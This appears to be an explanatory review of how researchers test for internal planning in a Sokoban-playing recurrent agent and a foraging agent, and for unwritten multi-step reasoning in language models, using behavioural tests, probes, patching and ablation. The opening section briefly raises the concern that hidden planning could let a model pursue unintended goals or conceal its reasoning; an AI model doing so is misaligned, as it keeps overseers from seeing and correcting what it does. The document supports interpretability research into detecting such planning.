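# Testing for internal planning in reinforcement learning agents and unwritten reasoning in language models

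## What internal planning and unwritten reasoning mean, and what can be mistaken for them

Internal planning is forming a sequence of future actions inside a neural network before the network takes any of them. Unwritten reasoning, also called implicit or latent reasoning, is multi-step computation in which a language model never writes down the intermediate results. Researchers have reported both in systems that weren't designed to do either. Some game-playing agents that learned by trial and error appear to form a route many moves long and revise it before acting, and some language models can answer a question that requires combining two facts without writing down the intermediate fact.

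Neither process leaves a direct trace in the output. Ma and Rui argue in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) that if models plan internally, tests of behaviour alone may underestimate what they can do. Nainani, Watts and colleagues add in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. A related worry is that trained networks could be internal optimisers, which search over options according to an objective they represent. Such claims are hard to judge because much simpler mechanisms can often produce the same moves and answers.

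### Networks, agents and written reasoning

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network takes an input, such as a board position or a piece of text, and processes it in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers it produces are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the input. So if the network makes a plan for a particular board, that plan should show up in the activations.

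A recurrent network carries some activations from one run to the next, so it can keep working on a position it has already received. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the recurrent network at the centre of the studies on the puzzle game Sokoban. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. In the version that most of these studies examine, three layers run three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. Experimenters can also add thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same observation again and computes, but its actions have no effect on the game.

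Most current language models use another design, the transformer. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state for each token. Each layer updates that list, partly by drawing on the hidden states of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which joins the input for the next pass. The number of layers limits how many steps a single pass can perform in sequence. Gemma-2-2B, a small model that Nainani and colleagues study, has 26 layers.

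A chain of thought avoids this limit. The model writes intermediate steps as text before its answer, later passes take that text as input, and people can read it. For example, a model asked which country the author of *Frankenstein* was born in may write "Mary Shelley" and then "England". A model that answers "England" straight away has either identified the author internally or reached the answer another way, such as through a stored association between the novel and the country. The unstated intermediate answer, Mary Shelley, is called the bridge entity, and an association that skips it is called a shortcut.

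Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward. In the set-up of Guez and colleagues, the network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate, v, of the reward still to come. Training makes the chosen action more probable if the reward that actually follows, g, is higher than v, and less probable if it is lower, by changing the network's weights in proportion to g − v. The agent is called model-free because it neither receives a model of its environment nor is explicitly trained to learn one. For example, training does not score the network on predicting the next board. By contrast, a model-based system such as MuZero learns an explicit model and runs a hand-written search algorithm on it. "Model-free" therefore describes how an agent learned and does not specify what the trained network computes. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking? (2025)*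 notes that developers have also used model-free reinforcement learning to train language models to write chains of thought.

### Sokoban and its irreversible moves

Sokoban is a puzzle on a walled grid in which the player must push every box onto a target. The player moves one square up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks it, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes. The training levels in the DRC studies have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight playable area, and an episode lasts at most about 120 moves. The agent receives a small penalty per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

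In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there. A push can even earn a reward while making the level unsolvable, and an agent that judges moves only by their immediate effect can't detect this. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, though this result applies to boards of any size and not to a particular eight-by-eight puzzle.

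The position below has two boxes (1 and 2), two targets (a and b) and the player (@). A # is a wall and a dot is open floor.

```
#########
#...#####
#...#####
#@.1a.2b#
#...#####
#########
```

It follows a pattern that *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) calls a Cutoff level. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Two steps to the right put box 1 on target a and earn a reward, but they also seal the corridor, so the player can never reach box 2. Pushing box 1 down out of the way fails too, because the box then rests against the bottom wall and the player cannot get underneath to push it back. To solve the puzzle, the player walks round below box 1 and pushes it up, goes through the gap, pushes box 2 onto b, returns, and brings box 1 back down and across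 to a. This takes 18 moves, and the first push already has to be correct.

### How researchers define planning

Guez and colleagues treat planning as a property of how an agent interacts with its environment, rather than of its internal workings. They imagine a network that has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, and they doubt that a definition of planning should exclude it merely because it carries out no explicit look-ahead. In their view, a planning agent should cope with new situations drawn from an enormous space of possible ones, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

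These marks have the advantage of being measurable, but Bush and colleagues object that something other than internal planning might produce planning-like behaviour in the environments studied. They instead define planning by the agent's internal process. A plan is a sequence of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They compare this with older usage. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes, and in reinforcement learning the word usually implies that the agent consults a model of the world. Bush and colleagues require the agent to predict consequences, but not to use an explicit model to do so.

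That "somehow" makes evaluation the hardest of their conditions to establish. Researchers can measure whether a network represents future moves and whether those representations influence its behaviour. It is harder to show that the network rejected a route *because* of a predicted consequence, and for this condition Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples in which the network replaces a naive route with a better one.

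Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, instead distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model m can use the network's current activations, z, and a possible later state of the board, s, to predict the action a that the agent will take in that state, so that a ≈ m(z, s) with sufficient accuracy on average. Second, changing z changes the agent's later actions in the way that m predicts. To search, the network must also generate several full or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the plan with the highest value.

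A network can count as planning under one definition but not another. For example, a network that holds a single route and keeps repairing it until it works may well show all the behavioural marks of planning, and it may have a causally represented plan, but it does not search. Whether it plans in Bush and colleagues' sense depends on whether dropping a blocked route counts as evaluating it. Researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the network plans.

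Ma and Rui draw a similar distinction for language models. Their test case is the rhyming couplet, in which the first line ends in, say, "fright" and the model has to write a second line ending in "night" or another rhyme. The hidden state at a given layer and position contains a planning-compatible representation if a simple classifier can recover the coming rhyme word from it substantially better than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site only if replacing it with the hidden state from a run with a different target rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Both notions concern one future word rather than a sequence of actions, so they are closer to look-ahead (using represented future moves or states to choose the present one) than to a full plan.

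Nainani and colleagues also require that planning affect the words leading up to the planned word. By their definition, a model plans for a later word if an internal feature promotes that word early on, and if suppressing the feature at that point removes the later word from the output and changes both the next word and at least one word in between. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, they count the model as improvising. They classify some cases as undecidable, for example when the later word already occurs in the prompt or when suppressing the feature makes the model produce nonsense.

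### What else could explain the same result

An agent might solve the corridor position because the same level occurred in training and the network stored the moves. If so, it should fail when someone moves the corridor up a row or lengthens it. Guez and colleagues guarded against such memorization by generating the levels with a program, 900,000 in the largest training set, and testing on separate ones. No agent can solve so many new layouts from a stored list of positions and moves. Memorization is harder to rule out in language models because their training text covers so much of what people have written. If a model answers the *Frankenstein* question at once, its training text may have mentioned the novel and the country together many times.

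A heuristic for the next action is harder to rule out as an explanation. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without comparing possible futures. One example is "push a box onto a free target beside it", which loses in two moves in the corridor position. But a better rule, such as "do not push a box into a passage with an unfilled target behind it", avoids the trap using only the present board. A right first move on one awkward level is therefore weak evidence of planning, since an agent with such a rule doesn't need to represent the later pushes. The agent's advantage should disappear on levels where the trap takes a form that the rule does not cover. In a couplet, the equivalent of a heuristic is improvisation, in which the model writes a plausible line and finds a rhyme when it gets to the end.

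An agent that performs better with extra thinking time may be planning, or it may be using a heuristic that takes several passes to compute. Extra time wouldn't help a network that applies its whole heuristic in one pass. But in a convolutional network such as the DRC, much of the information moves between neighbouring squares, so a heuristic that depends on the far end of a long corridor may need several passes before the relevant information reaches the squares where it is used.

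Another kind of network does represent future moves, but it holds only one plan, which it refines with multi-step heuristics. In the corridor position, the first draft could be "box 1 right to a, box 2 right to b". The path to box 2 crosses target a, which conflicts with the route for box 1, so a learned rule weakens the conflicting part until an upward push replaces it. Someone reading the activations would see a bad plan turn into a good one, and an agent that had to move too soon would make the greedy push. However, the network would never hold a second complete candidate plan with its own value.

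A network that searches would represent three competing options and their outcomes: pushing box 1 right seals a corridor, pushing it down traps a box, and pushing it up leads to a solved level. It would choose up because that option has the highest value. Search, unlike refinement, predicts that the rejected options and their outcomes are present in the activations, either at the same time or one after another. It also predicts that lowering the value attached to "up" would change the choice even if the route itself stays the same.

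Search can use heuristics, so finding heuristics in a system is not evidence against search. *Learning to Play (2026)* describes how classical game programs use heuristics to steer the search towards the branches that look best. The chess computer Deep Blue used this approach to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Taufeeque and colleagues also allow that a network may search with heuristics and partial models. They report with low confidence that the DRC lacks explicit search, and they consider most of their evidence compatible with either account. The distinction between heuristics and search may also be less sharp in a real network than in theory. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that two equally good routes were active in the DRC at the same time until one suppressed the other.

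### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, save the activations, label each example, fit the probe on one part of the data, and test it on another. A linear probe gives each label k a score, w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and picks the label with the highest score. One label that Bush and colleagues use is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it won't. For the winning line in the corridor position, the correct labels are "up" on box 1's square, "right" on box 2's square, "down" on the square just above box 1, and "never" everywhere else. If the agent were about to make the greedy push, the label on box 1's square would be "right". The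 probe could work out the answer by itself, so Bush and colleagues keep it tiny (160 parameters for a probe that reads a single square) and measure how much better it does than a second probe trained on the raw board.

Patching tests whether a piece of information affects a network's output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations at one place from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a second version of the corridor position has box 2 already on b, so that pushing box 1 to the right is correct. If copying the activations for the corridor squares from this version into the original makes the agent push right, then those activations carry the information that had kept it from doing so. Steering is a similar method that adds a direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run. Bush and colleagues add the probe's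 weights for the label they want, g′ = g + w_k. Both methods can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and a garbled output from such a state shows little about planning. Bush and colleagues found that steering too strongly made their interventions less successful.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by setting activations to zero or cutting the connections that carry them, and measures how much performance drops. The choice of comparison matters because damage to almost any part of a network can lower performance. When Taufeeque and colleagues tested which parts of the DRC's memory hold its plan, they cleared the stored values and let the network recompute what it could from the current board, so that only long-term information was lost. They also compared equal numbers of parts. Clearing 37 parts chosen at random from those they had identified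 as carrying the plan lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 remaining parts.

Interventions are necessary because a network can contain information that it does not use. A hidden state mixes many signals, and some will correlate with a future move only because both depend on the same features of the board. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe that predicted which box the agent would move next reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 74.2%, but editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5% of cases. In their 2025 work, they offered an explanation that applies at least to the probes that read directions of movement, which put weight on the parts of the network that carry the plan and also on parts that only vary along with them.

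Language models show the same gap between the information a probe can find and the information the model uses. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested, a probe can predict a couplet's coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but swapping that hidden state has almost no effect on the rhyme that follows. These models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The line break may hold a copy of the rhyme simply because attention gathers information from nearby words, whether or not anything later uses it.

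Negative results need similar care. If a linear probe finds nothing, the network may still store the information in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. An intervention that has no effect may have changed one copy of a plan and missed another. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect this happened when the DRC returned to its old route, because they had edited only the current square and the rest of the board still held contradictory information. The most demanding approach is to trace the mechanism by following how the weights turn one set of activations into the next.

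The table lists the rival explanations that each kind of test can rule out if its result favours planning. The last column covers the stronger claim that a network searches.

| Test | Memorised answer | Heuristic for the next action | Refining one plan, as against search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new puzzles or questions | Yes, if they differ enough from the training data | No | No |
| Gain from extra thinking time | Yes, for a fixed stored reply | Weakly; a slow heuristic can gain too | No |
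| Probe for future moves | No | No; the information may be unused | No, though several plans with values would be a hint |
| Patching or steering future moves | Partly, if the agent completes a new route | Yes, if the present move changes to fit | Only if changing an option's value changes the choice |
| Ablation of stored future moves | No | Yes, with a matched comparison | No |
| Tracing the mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the tracing is complete |

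## Testing a Sokoban agent's behaviour: extra thinking time and unfamiliar puzzles

Behavioural tests use only an agent's moves and scores, not its network's activations. Guez and colleagues used such tests in 2019 to argue that an agent can learn to plan from reward alone. They tested for each of their three marks of planning, using unseen levels, small training sets and extra time before the first move.

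### The DRC(3,3)

The version that did best in most of their experiments was the DRC(3,3), whose name gives the number of layers and the number of runs per time step. Each layer is a ConvLSTM (convolutional long short-term memory). A small convolutional network first converts the picture of the board into 32 numbers per square. Each ConvLSTM layer then holds two more lists of 32 numbers for each square, a memory c and an output h, and updates them on every run:

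c_new = f × c_old + i × u

h_new = o × tanh(c_new)

Here u is candidate new content, and f, i and o are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much old memory to keep, i sets how much new content to add, and o sets how much of the result to output. The layer computes all four from the three-by-three patch around the square. Its inputs are the encoded board, its own output from the previous run and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous run instead.

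Each layer has its own weights, which it uses at every square and in every run, so the network repeatedly applies a fixed set of local rules. Because a layer reads only neighbouring squares, information can travel about nine squares per time step this way. Information can also spread faster, because after each run the network takes the average and the maximum of each output over the whole board and passes them to all squares. After the third run, a final stage combines the information from all squares into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

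The model-free agent keeps its memory between time steps, so it could begin a computation before its first move and finish it several moves later, even though no part of its design resembles a search tree or a simulation of the game.

### New levels, extra boxes and small training sets

Guez and colleagues expected that a network that maps boards directly to moves would struggle with so many possible layouts, whereas a planner can work out an answer for each board it receives. They trained several networks on "unfiltered" levels, which they had not selected for difficulty, and tested them on separate levels. The table shows the share of test levels each network solved.

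| Network | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a memory for each square | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Shallower convolutional network without memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future boards with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, but its memory has no board layout | 5% | 74% |
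| ATreeC | Network shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Network modelled on value iteration, a classical planning method | 12% | 56% |

The DRC learned fastest and reached the highest final performance, but the ranking doesn't reliably indicate which networks plan. I2A, ATreeC and VIN all contain structure designed for planning, yet they performed worse than a plain convolutional network without any.

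Most unfiltered Sokoban levels are easy. To collect harder ones, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per time step, and erased its memory at every step so that it could not carry anything over from one move to the next. It still solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed ten times in a row as the medium set. For the hard set of 3,332 levels, they used a stronger DRC(3,3) as the filter.

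The gap between networks is wider on harder levels, but the cause is unclear. In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels after two billion training steps, while a ResNet with more than twice as many weights solved 59.4%. The ResNet, which has no memory, may just have been learning more slowly, because it did no worse on medium levels than the DRC did when the two were equally good at unfiltered ones. The ResNet solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels and 50.0% of medium levels after a billion steps, and the DRC solved 95.4% and 47.9% after 100 million.

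Success at a task is weak evidence of how an agent works internally, even when the agent has a built-in model of its environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on simple control tasks, including one with a pole on a moving cart. Two of these systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even though their models' predictions became inaccurate within a few steps.

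Tests further from the training conditions are more informative. Guez and colleagues trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5% and the DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%. I2A's developers had reported a 34% drop. Taufeeque and colleagues later replaced the DRC's output stage, which let its recurrent core solve some larger boards.

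Guez and colleagues tested data efficiency by cutting the training set to 10,000 levels. The DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for the DRC(1,1). If the networks were memorising levels, the DRC(3,3) should have had the bigger gap, since it is larger and has more capacity to store them. With only 1,000 training levels, both networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a varied set contains enough easy levels to help an agent work up to difficult ones.

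These results make memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out simple learned rules. A rule against sealing a corridor, for example, would work as well with seven boxes as with four, and an agent might learn it from a few thousand levels. The data-efficiency test also limited only the number of different levels, so the agent could still play each one many times.

### Extra thinking time

The test of thinking time holds the board and the weights fixed and changes only how often the network runs. Guez and colleagues gave five trained networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode, on the same 5,000 medium levels, and found an improvement of about 5%. A fully connected LSTM did not improve, so recurrent memory alone is not enough to produce the effect. Taufeeque and colleagues measured an improvement of 4.7% with six thinking steps, equivalent to 54 more layers of computation.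 In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary of the work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that the success rate rises up to six steps and then levels off or dips slightly. The paper places the dip beyond 16 steps.

Explicit search can benefit from much more time. On the hard set, Guez and colleagues compared a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers that run once per step, with a tree-search program that used a small DRC to suggest moves. The DRC solved 80% of the levels in less than 48 minutes, and the search program solved 94% in ten hours. The DRC(3,3)'s early plateau suggests that its computation soon settles, or that long waits put its memory into states that never arose in training.

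Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one example, it moved one box too soon and then blocked off a third while pushing a second towards its target. With thinking time, it pushed the second box onto its target first and solved the level. On another level, the extra time only made the agent's route longer.

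Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. This fits the idea that the network is working out a route, since a longer route should take longer to compute. But the DRC(1,1), which also benefits from thinking time, showed no such relationship.

The comparison with A* tests more directly for a particular kind of search. A* expands positions in order of the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining. Taufeeque and colleagues based this estimate on each box's distance from its nearest target, and counted how many positions A* expanded to solve each level. If the DRC worked in a similar way, levels that required more expansions should also have required more thinking steps. They found no correlation, apart from a weak one towards the end of the range. The DRC therefore probably doesn't resemble A* with this estimate. The result does not exclude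 search in general, because different levels would be difficult for a search with a better estimate.

The benefit of extra thinking time appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it as the difference between eight thinking steps and none, and most of it developed within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, even as the agent's overall success rate kept rising. They speculate that the agent was learning when medium levels require thought, and so needed the added steps less. A simpler possibility is that it had learned to solve many medium levels with less computation. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit emerges during training alongside the plans they read from the network's activations.

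### Pacing in circles

If extra time helps, an agent might learn to take it without being forced. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the DRC sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Every step in their version of the game carries a penalty of 0.1, so a six-step loop lowers the agent's reward by 0.6 and leaves the puzzle unchanged. They counted 13,702 of these loops on the medium levels. Most began in the first five steps of an episode, when a hasty push can do the most damage.

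Forced thinking largely replaces this pacing. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the experimenters waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels. So in most cases the extra time is enough without the movement.

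The original agent could not wait, because every action was a move. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained new versions with an added waiting action for 800 million steps. The penalty was still 0.1 for a move but between 0.05 and 0.1 for a wait, a reduction they describe as a bonus for waiting. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agents waited more and walked in circles less. The combined number of waiting and circling steps stayed about the same, and the share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60%. An agent that circled only by accident would have had less reason to replace circling with waiting. However, some circling continued, and the experiment does not show what the network computes while it waits.

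Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to read the agent's planned box movements from its activations. They compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent was not circling. On hard levels, the plan at the start of a cycle matched the agent's later behaviour less well, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% outside cycles. The score then rose 60% faster during cycles, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60. The plan also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

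This is the best evidence that pacing gives the network time to improve a plan, but the comparison matches steps by time, not by plan quality. A poor plan has more room to improve than a good one, so some of the faster change might have occurred without the cycle. The rates for individual steps also overlap, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some cycles are probably accidental.

Pacing doesn't require the network to decide to stop and think. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, so the network may not represent this at all. Training could also produce pacing by making the agent unlikely to push a box until its activations favour a particular push. Until then, it would make harmless moves.

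### A foraging agent in an open-ended world

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and has one goal. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a less tidy environment called ForageWorld. The agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares but sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. It has to find water and patches of food that run out and slowly refill, while it avoids predators and gets enough sleep. Each episode takes place in a new arena. The reward at each step is

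R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

so the agent earns the maximum of 0.5 while all four levels are above half.

The agent is a standard recurrent network with 512 memory units and no model of its environment. After training, it explored each new arena in gradually widening loops from its starting position. Later in the episode, it mostly walked straight to food patches it had already found. An agent without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

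To learn how the agent chose between patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at its situation 50 steps before each meal and fitted a statistical model to its choices. The agent preferred patches it had visited recently and where it had seen more food and met fewer predators. This shows that the agent remembers several things about each patch and uses them. But the fitted model is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it scores each patch by a weighted sum of facts about the past and includes no future states. If the model describes the choices well, the choices are weak evidence of planning.

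Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore also examined the agent's activations. Using a linear decoder, they predicted its position relative to the start of the episode 50 to 100 steps ahead, more accurately than a baseline built from its average movement. They interpret this as a capacity for long-range planning. However, one can infer a good deal about the agent's later position from its current position alone, because it covers little ground per step, spends about a quarter of its time asleep and often returns to its starting point. A network that represents only the agent's current position could therefore support some of these predictions.

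The agent was trained to report its own position as well as to earn reward. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position objective, the decoder's accuracy dropped to chance, so reward alone did not produce positions that the decoder could read. The agent's performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, and its patterns of movement hardly changed. Behaviour that looked planned therefore continued without the representation that was supposed to support it, unless the network still held the information in a form that the decoder could not read.

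### Planning or a slow heuristic

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later article with the same title, acknowledge that implicit planning is very hard to identify from behaviour alone. An agent that walks towards food may have planned its route, but it may also be choosing each step from memory or following a simple rule. For Sokoban, the main alternative explanation that the thinking-time test doesn't rule out is a heuristic that takes several passes to compute.

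Suppose the DRC learned to mark squares where a box would get stuck. On the first run it marks the corners. On later runs it marks squares from which a box can only reach already marked squares, and it applies the same method to passages that a box would block. The agent then avoids pushing a box onto any marked square. With more time, the map of marked squares becomes more complete and the agent makes fewer fatal pushes, until no squares are left to mark and the benefit levels off. Levels with long chains of dependencies need more runs. The agent would also benefit from walking in circles while the map is incomplete.

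Such a network would improve with thinking time, generalise to new levels and pace in cycles, all without representing a sequence of future actions. It is harder to explain why the plan improves faster during cycles, but that result comes from a probe, not from behaviour. A map of dangerous squares also need not show which way the agent will eventually push each box. If the activations contain those directions before the agent moves, and changing them changes its route, the map is not a sufficient explanation.

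## Reading a Sokoban agent's plan from its activations and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps to find out whether the DRC stores the directions of later pushes and acts on them. Their agent solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels and, like the earlier versions, did better on medium and hard levels when given thinking steps.

### Choosing what to look for

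A probe can detect only what it is trained to detect, so the procedure starts with a guess about the form of the plan. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues therefore expected the network to store its plan square by square, with the plan for each square held in the corresponding part of its memory.

They chose two labels, which they call concepts, for every square. The box push direction is the direction of the next push that moves a box off the square. The agent approach direction is the direction in which the player will be moving when it next steps onto the square. Both can be up, down, left, right or never. In the corridor position, the winning route takes the player through the entrance, so the approach direction on target a is "right". After the greedy push, a box stays on that square permanently, so the approach direction is "never".

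Both labels describe what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after the episode ended. They recorded the agent's moves and then labelled every earlier board. The labels change over the episode because, once the player has stepped onto a square, that square's label refers to the next visit, if there is one.

These labels give places and directions but no times. If the player will cross a square twice, the label covers only the first crossing, and if two boxes both have a route, the labels don't show which one moves first. They therefore don't specify a full sequence of actions. The definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use allows for this because it requires only the right move in a given later state of the board.

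Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan in a more obvious format, as an ordered list of moves. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes read one layer's activations for the whole board and had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the single-square probes, but they did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The network does not seem to store its plan as a timed list, at least not one that a linear probe can read. This negative result matters because it shows that the procedure can reject a plausible guess.

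### Probe scores and why accuracy misleads

Bush and colleagues trained a probe for each of the network's three layers. The network runs three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The input to each probe was the 32 memory numbers at one square after the last tick. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, where seven numbers record what is on each square. The raw board already gives some information about the future, since a box that is not yet on a target will probably move.

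Almost any probe would score well on accuracy. If the corridor position filled a standard eight-by-eight board, the box push direction would be "never" on 61 of the 64 squares. A probe that output "never" for every square would be right 95% of the time without containing any information about the plan.

Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1. For each label, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. The label's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five labels, so "up" counts as much as "never" even though it is far rarer. In a test set with the proportions of the corridor example, the probe that always predicts "never" would have an F1 of about 0.98 for that label and zero for the other four, so its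 macro F1 would be 0.20.

The real comparison probe is not much better. Given one square of the raw board, it never predicts that a box will go up, down or left, and its F1 for "right" is 0.31. The table shows macro F1 scores calculated from the per-label scores that Bush and colleagues report.

| What the probe reads | Box push direction | Agent approach direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
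| Raw board, three by three squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Layer 1 memory, one square | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2 memory, one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Layer 3 memory, one square | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Layer 2 memory, three by three squares | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A probe that reads nine squares instead of one scores twice as high on the raw board, but only slightly higher on the network's memory. So the memory already holds the information about each square at that square's position, as Bush and colleagues had guessed. Probes that read patches of up to seven by seven squares show the same pattern.

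The raw board is a weak baseline, because no linear probe can work out a route through a maze of walls. The comparison still shows that the network, not the probe, predicted the pushes, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that prediction.

### Watching the plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from particular boxes to particular targets. Within the agent's first few moves, they often showed a full solution. The arrows for boxes had fewer mistakes than those for the player, and most of the player's mistakes were in its walks between pushes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network mainly plans routes for the boxes and fits the player's movements around them.

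They then decoded the arrows after each step, or after each tick, on levels they had designed by hand. On one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the player could not have got behind it for the next push or reached another box. Over the following ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. On another level, the arrows showed two boxes going to the same target for three ticks, although the level could be solved only if a particular one of them went there. By the fifth tick, the arrows showed the other box going to a different target.

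Revisions like these are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The arrows also tended to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, along several routes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later supported this reading with evidence from the weights.

In five example levels, a wall appeared across the planned route after the first step, and the arrows shifted to a new route each time. In five others, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route. The arrows switched to it in three levels and stayed on the old route in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as finished. Keeping the old route would fit a system that repairs a route only when something is wrong with it, since a system that compared all available routes by length should have switched every time. However, five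 levels provide only weak evidence for this explanation.

The network's activations also encoded routes between boxes and targets on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards from which the experimenters had removed the player. Boards without a player are far from anything in training, since no action can affect them. On some of these boards, the arrows marking the routes later vanished, and Bush and colleagues have no explanation for this.

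All of this evidence is descriptive. The examples come from levels built to make the pattern easy to see, so they do not show how often the network revises a bad route on ordinary levels. They show that one set of arrows replaced another, but not why.

### Better plans with more ticks

To measure how plans develop across many episodes, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra ticks, and they decoded the plan after each one. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels in all three layers.

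The score measures agreement with what the agent later did, and an agent can follow a bad plan. A rising score therefore shows that the network is settling on a route, but does not by itself show that the route is improving. Both are probably happening here, because the same thinking steps also help the agent solve more levels.

Levels with corridors of different lengths connect the thinking steps more closely to the contents of the plan. Bush and colleagues based these levels on the corridor position and made versions with corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to solve half of the levels with 10-square corridors, and three for 14-square corridors.

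The decoded arrows suggest why. In the longest corridors, the player's planned path at first ran straight into the nearby box and would have pushed it onto the target at the entrance. During the thinking steps, a second path grew backwards from the box at the far end. When this path reached the entrance, the first planned move changed, and the plan was now to push the near box out of the way. A spreading danger signal would also take longer in a long corridor, but these arrows trace a path that the player later walks.

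Bush and colleagues also compared probe scores with the benefit of thinking time over training. They saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each version, since the labels depend on how that version plays. They then counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each version solved when given five thinking steps. The versions with better probe scores gained more from thinking time.

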